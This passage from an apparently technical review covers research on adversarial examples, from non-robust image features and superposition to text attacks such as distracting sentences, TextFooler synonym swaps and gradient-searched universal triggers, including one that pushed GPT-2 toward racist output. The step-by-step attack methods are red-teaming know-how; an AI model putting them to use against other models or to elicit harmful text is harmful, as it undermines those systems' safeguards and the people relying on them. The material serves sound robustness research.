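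The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad animal classes, it scored 64.4%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. If they had been meaningless noise, the network could only have learned to label birds as cats, and it would have failed the test.

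In another version, the researchers chose each image's new label at random. Accuracy was higher, at 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, but the fixed order is the stricter test because the visible content always suggests the wrong label. They also scored the fixed-order CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, so that "cat" counted as correct for a bird, and its accuracy was 16.2%. It had therefore learned more from the tiny alterations than from the visible animals. When they used a robust network to make the altered images, the result reversed, and the network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

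### The link to transfer

The proposed explanation for transfer is that two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the images with shifted labels, which they had made using a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often, and the pattern held for targeted attacks.

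This is what the explanation predicts, but five points on a plot are limited evidence, and the researchers gave no correlation coefficient. An architecture might do well on the first measure and badly on the second because it resembles ResNet-50, rather than because of non-robust features.

### The 2019 discussion

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to comment on these experiments. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the commenters reproduced many of the results and reported no failed attempts. Their objections were mostly about what the results meant.

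Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features, such as a slight shift towards the typical colors of the new class. He trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the images with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Robust features therefore account for a good part of the 63.3%, possibly more than this test shows, because a linear classifier gives only a lower bound. Trained on the images with shifted labels, it classified 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is much better evidence for non-robust features.

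Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that correlates with the label but that an attacker can reverse. This counts as a useful non-robust feature, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* but pointed out that such mixtures could not explain the experiment with shifted labels, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

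Eric Wallace, who also worked on the universal triggers for text, showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as the errors a model makes on its own training data. He saw the original result as a case of copying one model's knowledge into another. The reply was that this knowledge consists of features, and that copying it would help on ordinary images only if those features were useful there.

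#### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran's objection bears most directly on transfer. He built examples that fooled one network $f$ into giving a target label $t$ while ten other networks $f_i$ still gave the correct label $y$, by minimizing

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

With the limit of 8/255, these examples fooled the source network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. On a newly trained network not used to construct them, they produced the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

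He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on these examples classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned from the visible content and learned nothing useful from the alterations. Nakkiran concluded that networks also have "bugs", weaknesses that do not correspond to any pattern in the data.

He illustrated this with a task that has no fragile patterns, in which a network distinguishes almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 10% of the 10,000 training labels were wrong and a ResNet-18 memorized nearly all of them, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorized the errors.

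Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's results strengthened their account of transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. When they added his examples to the plot of the five architectures, the new point lay close to the trend line.

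The reply is convincing on transfer, but less so on how strongly networks prefer non-robust features. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment using ordinary PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible content. With a limit on the total change instead, the figures were 33.2% correct and 27.3% shifted. The preference that Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on the kind of attack.

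### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Non-robust features may overlap with the ones people use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, they combined the two earlier constructions. They trained networks on slightly altered images with shifted labels, so that only non-robust features helped, and tested them on images filtered through a robust network to leave only robust features. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, these networks should do no better than guessing.

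On nine classes of ImageNet photographs, they scored 21.8% to 24.4% across the four filtered test sets, compared with 11.1% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, they scored 11.1% to 14.3%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. The evidence for entanglement is therefore much clearer on the larger ImageNet photographs.

Springer and colleagues also report that attacks built on robust classifiers transfer better than attacks built on ordinary ones. A possible explanation is that robust and non-robust features share underlying patterns, so a change that alters robust features may also alter many non-robust features in other networks. The result would be surprising if transfer depended only on non-robust features, because robust training is supposed to remove them.

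### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores its features. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. Let $v_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, with a length of 1, and $a_j$ its strength. A later layer that reads feature $j$ from the activation $h$ gets

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

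The sum is interference from other features. On ordinary inputs it stays small because few features are active at once. But if 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05 and an attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading rises by 0.5, even though feature $j$ itself has not changed. Many small effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they had to estimate superposition indirectly, from how well a second network could break the activations down into separate features. The second network did this better for robust models. In the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD attacks activated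 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, applied the idea to transfer. Their toy networks had to compress evidence for seven classes into two dimensions. The best attack depends on the angles between the class directions, so two networks with the same angles have the same weaknesses, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. The researchers controlled how similar the angles were by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data:

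| Inputs in the training data | Arrangement across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Varied widely | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Correlated across all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

This adds a condition to Ilyas and colleagues' account. The networks in the first row learned the same classes from the same kind of data, but attacks rarely transferred between them. Learning the same features was not enough for attacks to transfer when the networks arranged those features differently.

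The evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, then tested whether the overlaps between class directions matched how attacks on one class affected the others. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In networks without a narrow layer, strong regularization, which pushes a network to use fewer dimensions, raised the correlation to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

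The two accounts may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the features they dropped had interfered more with other features than the ones they kept.

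### The prediction for text

On this account, an attack on text should transfer to the extent that the source and target models have learned the same brittle patterns. Two classifiers trained on SNLI have seen "nobody" mainly in contradictions, so adding the word should mislead both. A string that exploits a quirk of only one model should fail on others, as Nakkiran's images did.

The prediction is less definite for chat models. These models may share much of their training text but differ in their tokenizers and in how their developers trained them to refuse requests, so whether an attack transfers should depend on which of these it exploits. The superposition results suggest that transfer may also depend on how the models arrange what they have learned. These experiments all used images or synthetic data, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

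## Text classifiers and the surface cues they relied on, 2016 to 2020

An attacker cannot change a token slightly, and one new word can change the right answer, so researchers who moved from images to text had to find other changes that would mislead a model but not a reader. The models from this period are out of date, but the experiments showed how heavily many of them relied on surface cues. Like non-robust features, surface cues help a model on ordinary data and let an attacker mislead it, but people can see them.

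*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) distinguishes two weaknesses. An oversensitive model changes its output when the input is altered but keeps its meaning, as happens with altered images. An overstable model gives the same output even though the meaning has changed. For example, it might treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

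### Character edits, synonyms and added sentences

Attacks that edit characters turn a familiar word into one the model does not recognize, and count on readers to correct the spelling. *HotFlip*'s change from "mood" to "mooP" is an example. A 2018 attack based largely on misspellings succeeded on 86.7% of film reviews against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. It changed 6.9% of the words, according to Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

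Synonym substitution keeps the spelling correct, but many words have several meanings, so a synonym may not fit the context. In one of Jin and colleagues' failed examples, "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money".

An attacker can also add a sentence without changing the original text. The new sentence must not contradict the correct answer, but this is easier than finding a perfect synonym. Added sentences can test for overstability, whereas character edits and synonyms test for oversensitivity.

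### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the answer is "Prague" and the model gives "in Prague", the two shares are 50% and 100%, and the F1 score is 67%.

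They built each distracting sentence in four steps, illustrated here with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
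3. About 50 grammar rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and remove sentences that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

The attack then tried each approved version at the end of the paragraph and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When the researchers instead added a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, the average fell to about 47%.

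People were much harder to distract. Their score fell from 92.6% to 89.2% when a random sentence was added, and to 79.5% under the full attack. The 79.5% figure exaggerates the effect, because the full attack takes the worst result from up to five versions and people occasionally make mistakes anyway. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

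The models seemed to rely on word overlap between the text and the question. One of them, an ensemble called BiDAF, kept its correct answer under attack more often when the original paragraph repeated part of the question. The paragraph contained a four-word sequence from the question in 41.5% of the cases where the attack failed and 21.0% of the cases where it succeeded.

A second attack did not require the added text to make sense. It searched for ten words, many of them from the question, that would lower a particular model's score. The average F1 score of four models fell to 6.7%, but these strings worked less well on other models than the grammatical sentences did. The table shows attacks built on a single BiDAF model and then tried on Match-LSTM, which has a different design.

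| Text added to the paragraph | F1 on BiDAF (source) | F1 on Match-LSTM (target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 71.4% |
| Grammatical sentence | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Ten words without grammar | 4.8% | 58.4% |

This fits the prediction from the image experiments. Both models tended to match words, so a sentence that exploited word matching misled both. The nonsense strings probably also exploited quirks of the source model.

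Training on distracting sentences helped only against the same kind of sentence. After this training, BiDAF's score under attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, but it was only 39.2% when Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. Networks trained on FGSM examples failed against PGD in much the same way.

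### Synonym substitution against BERT

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Its main target was BERT, a transformer that Google researchers had trained on general text and that others could train further for a particular task. The attack is black-box, but it needs the model's confidence scores.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model relies on it. If $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, the importance of a word $w$ is

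$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without that word. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative. If its confidence falls to 60% without "contrived" and to 94% without "characters", the two words score 0.35 and 0.01, so the attack starts with "contrived". If a deletion changes the label, the program also adds the increase in confidence in the new label. It leaves out common function words such as "the".

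For the most important word, the program finds up to 50 words with similar vectors in a table designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps those with the same part of speech and tries each in the sentence. A separate model compares each new sentence with the old one, and the program rejects replacements that change the sentence too much. If any of the remaining words change the classifier's answer, the program chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the old one and stops. Otherwise, it chooses the word that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next most important word.

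In one review, the program changed an LSTM's answer by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The next table gives the results for BERT on 1,000 test examples from each dataset.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
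| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics (AG) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

The ranking step accounts for much of the effect. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2%.

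Adversarial film reviews transferred poorly between models. Two older networks correctly classified 84.1% and 85.1% of the IMDB examples that had fooled BERT. On SNLI, the corresponding figures were 58.2% and 54.6%. The models may have shared more brittle patterns on SNLI, but some of the word replacements may also have changed the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat. If "kid" is replaced with "girl", the sentence no longer follows from the premise, so a model is right to change its answer.

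### How many of the examples were valid

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that this problem was common. They list four constraints that an attack on text may have to meet, depending on its purpose:

- The meaning stays the same.
- The text remains grammatical.
- The new text shares most of its characters with the original.
- Readers do not suspect that someone has altered it.

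TextFooler often broke the constraints it was supposed to meet. In one example about a film, it replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average rating was 3.28 out of 5, where 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant "agree". A grammar checker found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's examples, and in 38% of the examples from TextFooler and an earlier attack combined. People could tell altered short reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

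Jin and colleagues reported much better ratings, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 on short film reviews. Morris and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question affects the ratings, because two sentences that differ by one word may seem "similar" even if that word reverses the meaning.

They then ran the same search against BERT again, with stricter limits. They set the minimum similarity for words and sentences by asking people which changes preserved the meaning, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for how well the meaning was preserved rose to about 4.

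| Dataset | ASR with TextFooler's limits | ASR with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. Most of TextFooler's apparent success therefore depended on replacements that were not close synonyms.

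The low success rates measure how often this particular search succeeded under these limits, not how often valid adversarial examples exist, so they do not show that BERT is robust. Some valid examples remained, such as a negative review that BERT labeled positive after "film" became "films". The search may have missed others because strict automatic limits can reject acceptable replacements, and because it tried only synonyms, not paraphrases of whole sentences.

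Automatic checks can also fail in the other direction. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, replaced words in ordinary sentences so that a language model assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. People still tended to find the original more natural, even when the model was GPT-2, the one that agreed best with their judgments.

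Jin and colleagues had found that training BERT on adversarial examples raised its accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found that such training made no significant difference to robustness.

### Words that give away the label

A high score on ordinary test data does not show that a model understands the task, because the model may rely on surface cues that occur in both the training and test data. Each SNLI example has a first sentence, the premise, and a second, the hypothesis. Researchers label the pair as entailment, contradiction, or, if it shows neither, neutral. Nobody should be able to choose the right label reliably from the hypothesis alone.

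In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on individual words and pairs of neighboring words from the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), another group's hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

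The cues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, often using shortcuts. To contradict the premise, they added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions included an example of this, in which two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a reason or purpose.

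Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between a word $w$ and a label $c$ by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The second form compares the label's frequency among hypotheses containing the word with its frequency among all hypotheses. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of all three labels, and "nobody" occurs in 100 hypotheses, of which 90 are contradictions. The word raises the probability of a contradiction from 33% to 90%, so its PMI with that label is ln(0.90/0.333), or about 0.99. A word with no link to the label would score 0. A classifier that labeled all 100 pairs as contradictions would get 90 right without using the premises.

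Rare words can score highly by chance, so the researchers added 100 to each count. If the other ten hypotheses with "nobody" are split evenly between the other two labels, the counts become 190, 105 and 105. The share of contradictions falls to 47.5% and the PMI to 0.35. A word with the same proportions but 10,000 occurrences would still score about 0.97.

Even the strongest cue words were fairly rare, so the classifier's 67.0% accuracy came from many cues together. Length was another cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

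The researchers then tested whether full models, which read both sentences, did better when these cues were available. They called a test pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it did not. The best of three models scored 93.4% on easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on hard ones. On one MultiNLI test set, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps suggest that the models relied heavily on the cues, although some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons. Wallace and colleagues' later experiment with "nobody" is more direct evidence, because they added the cue themselves and the model's answers changed.

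Removing the easy examples from the training data would not solve the problem. If all contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would appear only in examples with the other two labels and become a cue for them.

### Word overlap

A cue can also depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predicted entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 such pairs supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. A model that followed the rule would be right on 89% of these pairs, so training would do little to correct it.

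To test this, they built a dataset called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. In half the templates, the premise entails the hypothesis, and in the other half it does not. The words overlap in both halves, so a model that relies on overlap will fail on the second half. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's own test set. Its results on HANS were very different:

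| Overlap between the sentences | Example without entailment | Accuracy with entailment | Accuracy without entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Consecutive words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

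Guessing would give 50% in every cell of the last two columns. Three older models did no better overall. Some of the sentences are difficult for people too, and crowd workers scored 76%. But the workers were about equally accurate on examples with and without entailment, so they were probably not relying on overlap.

BERT always classified "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet in other experiments it distinguished subjects from objects well enough to match verbs with their subjects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the training data. When they added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%.

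Some of this improvement could come from memorizing the templates. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a separate dataset of comparisons with overlapping words. On pairs where the first sentence did not entail the second, the additional training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had learned to rely less on word overlap, but this did not carry over to every new kind of sentence.

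### Surface cues and large language models in 2025 and 2026

The cues remain in the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction in SNLI. Hypotheses written by a language model also contain such cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

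Overlap still misleads some newer classifiers. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models labeled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, although only half are, so they must have misclassified at least 89% of the other half.

The evidence is less direct for large language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models usually did better on sentence pairs with more word overlap, but the pairs with less overlap were paraphrases, which may have been harder for other reasons. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a 2025 study of arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols found that models fell back on the meanings they had already learned.

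*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a less visible cue, a sentence's grammatical structure, which models associate with a subject area. Accuracy drops when a familiar structure appears in a different subject area. The researchers consider their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data containing the pattern. They also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

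Older word-level attacks seem to work poorly on newer systems. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tried TextFooler and similar attacks on fact-checking systems built around large language models, and the attacks succeeded at most 3.90% of the time. But these attacks need confidence scores, which the systems do not provide, so the researchers had to build the adversarial examples on other models. The low success rate may reflect poor transfer from those models as much as greater robustness.

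## Universal triggers, 2019 to 2021: one string for every input

TextFooler and most other early attacks on text build a new adversarial example for each input. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues looked for one short string that would mislead a model on almost any input of a given kind. Finding such a trigger requires white-box access to some model, but anyone can then paste it into a text.

The idea came from image research, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that one fixed pattern of small pixel changes could fool a classifier on most pictures. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), two other groups brought the idea to text in 2019. Behjati and colleagues searched for a sequence of words. Gao and Oates found a small vector that caused errors when they added it to the embedding of every token. This is a representation-space attack, so it doesn't produce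 a string that anyone could type. Nearly all the models in these experiments are small and outdated.

### HotFlip: several changes to one text

Wallace and colleagues took the main step of their search from HotFlip, the gradient-based method for ranking swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues had designed it to combine several character changes in one text. It does this by beam search, which keeps the few best partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and extends each by one more change. The score of three changes $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ is the sum of their estimated effects, each computed on the text as the earlier changes have left it:

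$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text and $x_k$ is the text after the first $k$ changes. Keeping 10 texts through 20 changes takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing every change exactly would take about 7 million forward passes in the earlier example of a 500-character text.

The beam search fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of items, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

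Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered news, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training with noise added to the embeddings left the success rate at 87.43%. To save time, the training program made all its changes after a single backward pass, while the test attack used the full beam search.

### One loss averaged over many inputs

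A trigger has to work on texts the attacker has not seen. Wallace and colleagues therefore minimized the average loss for the target label over many inputs. For $N$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the problem is

$$\min_{s} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(s; x_i), \tilde{y}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the trigger, the semicolon joins it to the text, $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. In practice, each step of the search uses one batch of texts.

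A trigger with a low average loss can still have a low success rate. Suppose a classifier has two labels and one trigger gives losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.9 on three reviews, an average of 1.1. The wrong label gets a probability of 82% on the first two reviews, so the trigger fools the classifier twice. Another trigger gives losses of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, for a lower average of 0.8, but the wrong label's probability stays below 50% each time, so the trigger never fools the classifier. The researchers therefore measured success separately, on examples they had not used in the search.

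The search goes as follows:

1. The program puts a neutral string, such as "the the the", in front of every text in a batch.
2. It computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token.
3. For each position in the trigger, it estimates how much every token in the vocabulary would change the loss.
4. It runs the model with each of the best candidates, between 20 and 100 per position depending on the task, and keeps those with the lowest actual loss.
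5. It repeats the process on new batches until the trigger stops changing.

The estimate in step 3 is HotFlip's formula with the sign of the goal reversed, because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the target label:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{e}' \in \mathcal{V}} \; (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all token embeddings. Suppose that the current token has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−1.0, 0.5).

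| Candidate embedding | Difference from the current one | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.0) | (0.7, −0.1) | −0.70 − 0.05 = −0.75 |
| (0.1, −0.8) | (−0.1, −0.9) | 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.30 + 0.40 = +0.10 |

The program would rank (0.9, 0.0) first and pass over (0.5, 0.9).

As in HotFlip, a long jump between embeddings can make the ranking wrong. Suppose that the loss curves upwards along the first coordinate, with a second derivative of 3. Each estimate then needs a correction of 1.5 times the square of the move along that coordinate. For (0.9, 0.0), the correction is 1.5 × 0.49, or 0.735, and the loss falls by only 0.015. For (0.1, −0.8), the correction is 0.015, and the loss still falls by 0.335. A forward pass computes the actual loss, so it would show that (0.1, −0.8) is the better choice.

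The researchers also tried a method closer to projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in embedding space and then moves to the nearest real token, but it converged more slowly. Restarting the search from random strings led to similar final losses, so each model probably had many effective triggers.

### Sentiment and sentence pairs

Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their triggers for film reviews, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews reduced it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

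They also attacked a classifier that used ELMo, a system that computes each word's vector from its context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to search, so they searched over characters. One four-character nonsense word lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

On SNLI, putting one ordinary word in front of the hypothesis brought accuracy on some labels close to zero. To find such words, the researchers averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). They left a third model, a version of DA with ELMo, out of the search. The table gives some of the results.

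| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | None | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

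"Championship" made DA label 98.40% of the entailment pairs neutral, not contradictory as "nobody" did.

The near-zero scores on entailment are weaker evidence for the gradient search than they seem, because random strings can produce them too. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested ESIM with 256 random three-word strings and kept the most damaging one, which lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.36%. Random strings were less effective on sentiment. The best one left accuracy on positive reviews at 49.17%, compared with 18.92% for a trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search, so the gradient mattered much more there.

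### Reading comprehension and GPT-2

To attack a model trained on SQuAD, the attacker adds a phrase to the paragraph and tries to make the model select it as the answer. Wallace and colleagues fixed one answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for the words around it. One trigger for "when" questions was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british".

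The researchers built the triggers on BiDAF and then tested them on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo and one with word vectors built from characters. The figures in brackets are the success rates when they added only the chosen answer, without the surrounding words.

| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
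|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% (0.6%) | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |
| Who | 48.3% (13.8%) | 21.9% (14.5%) | 4.2% (1.0%) | 15.4% (10.4%) |
| When | 44.0% (28.6%) | 20.8% (19.2%) | 31.4% (26.5%) | 18.0% (7.7%) |
| Where | 46.7% (16.9%) | 9.4% (5.4%) | 5.9% (0.6%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |

On BiDAF, the words around the target answer matter, and they also work with other answers. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and leaving the rest of the trigger unchanged raised the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%.

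The same search works on a model that generates text, but the attacker aims for a kind of content because they cannot expect one exact output. The researchers wrote about thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that would make those statements more probable in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The search produced a meaningless string, and 63 of 100 texts that GPT-2 generated after it contained explicitly racist statements. When the researchers used only the one word in the string that names a group of people, 2 of 100 texts did.

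The 63% figure is weaker evidence of a universal attack than the classification results are. The model generated all 100 texts from the trigger alone, without any user text, so the figure does not measure how well the trigger works across inputs. The researchers labeled the texts themselves and acknowledged that such judgments are subjective. Their four categories add up to 110%, so either at least one share is wrong or some texts received two labels.

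#### The abstract's figures

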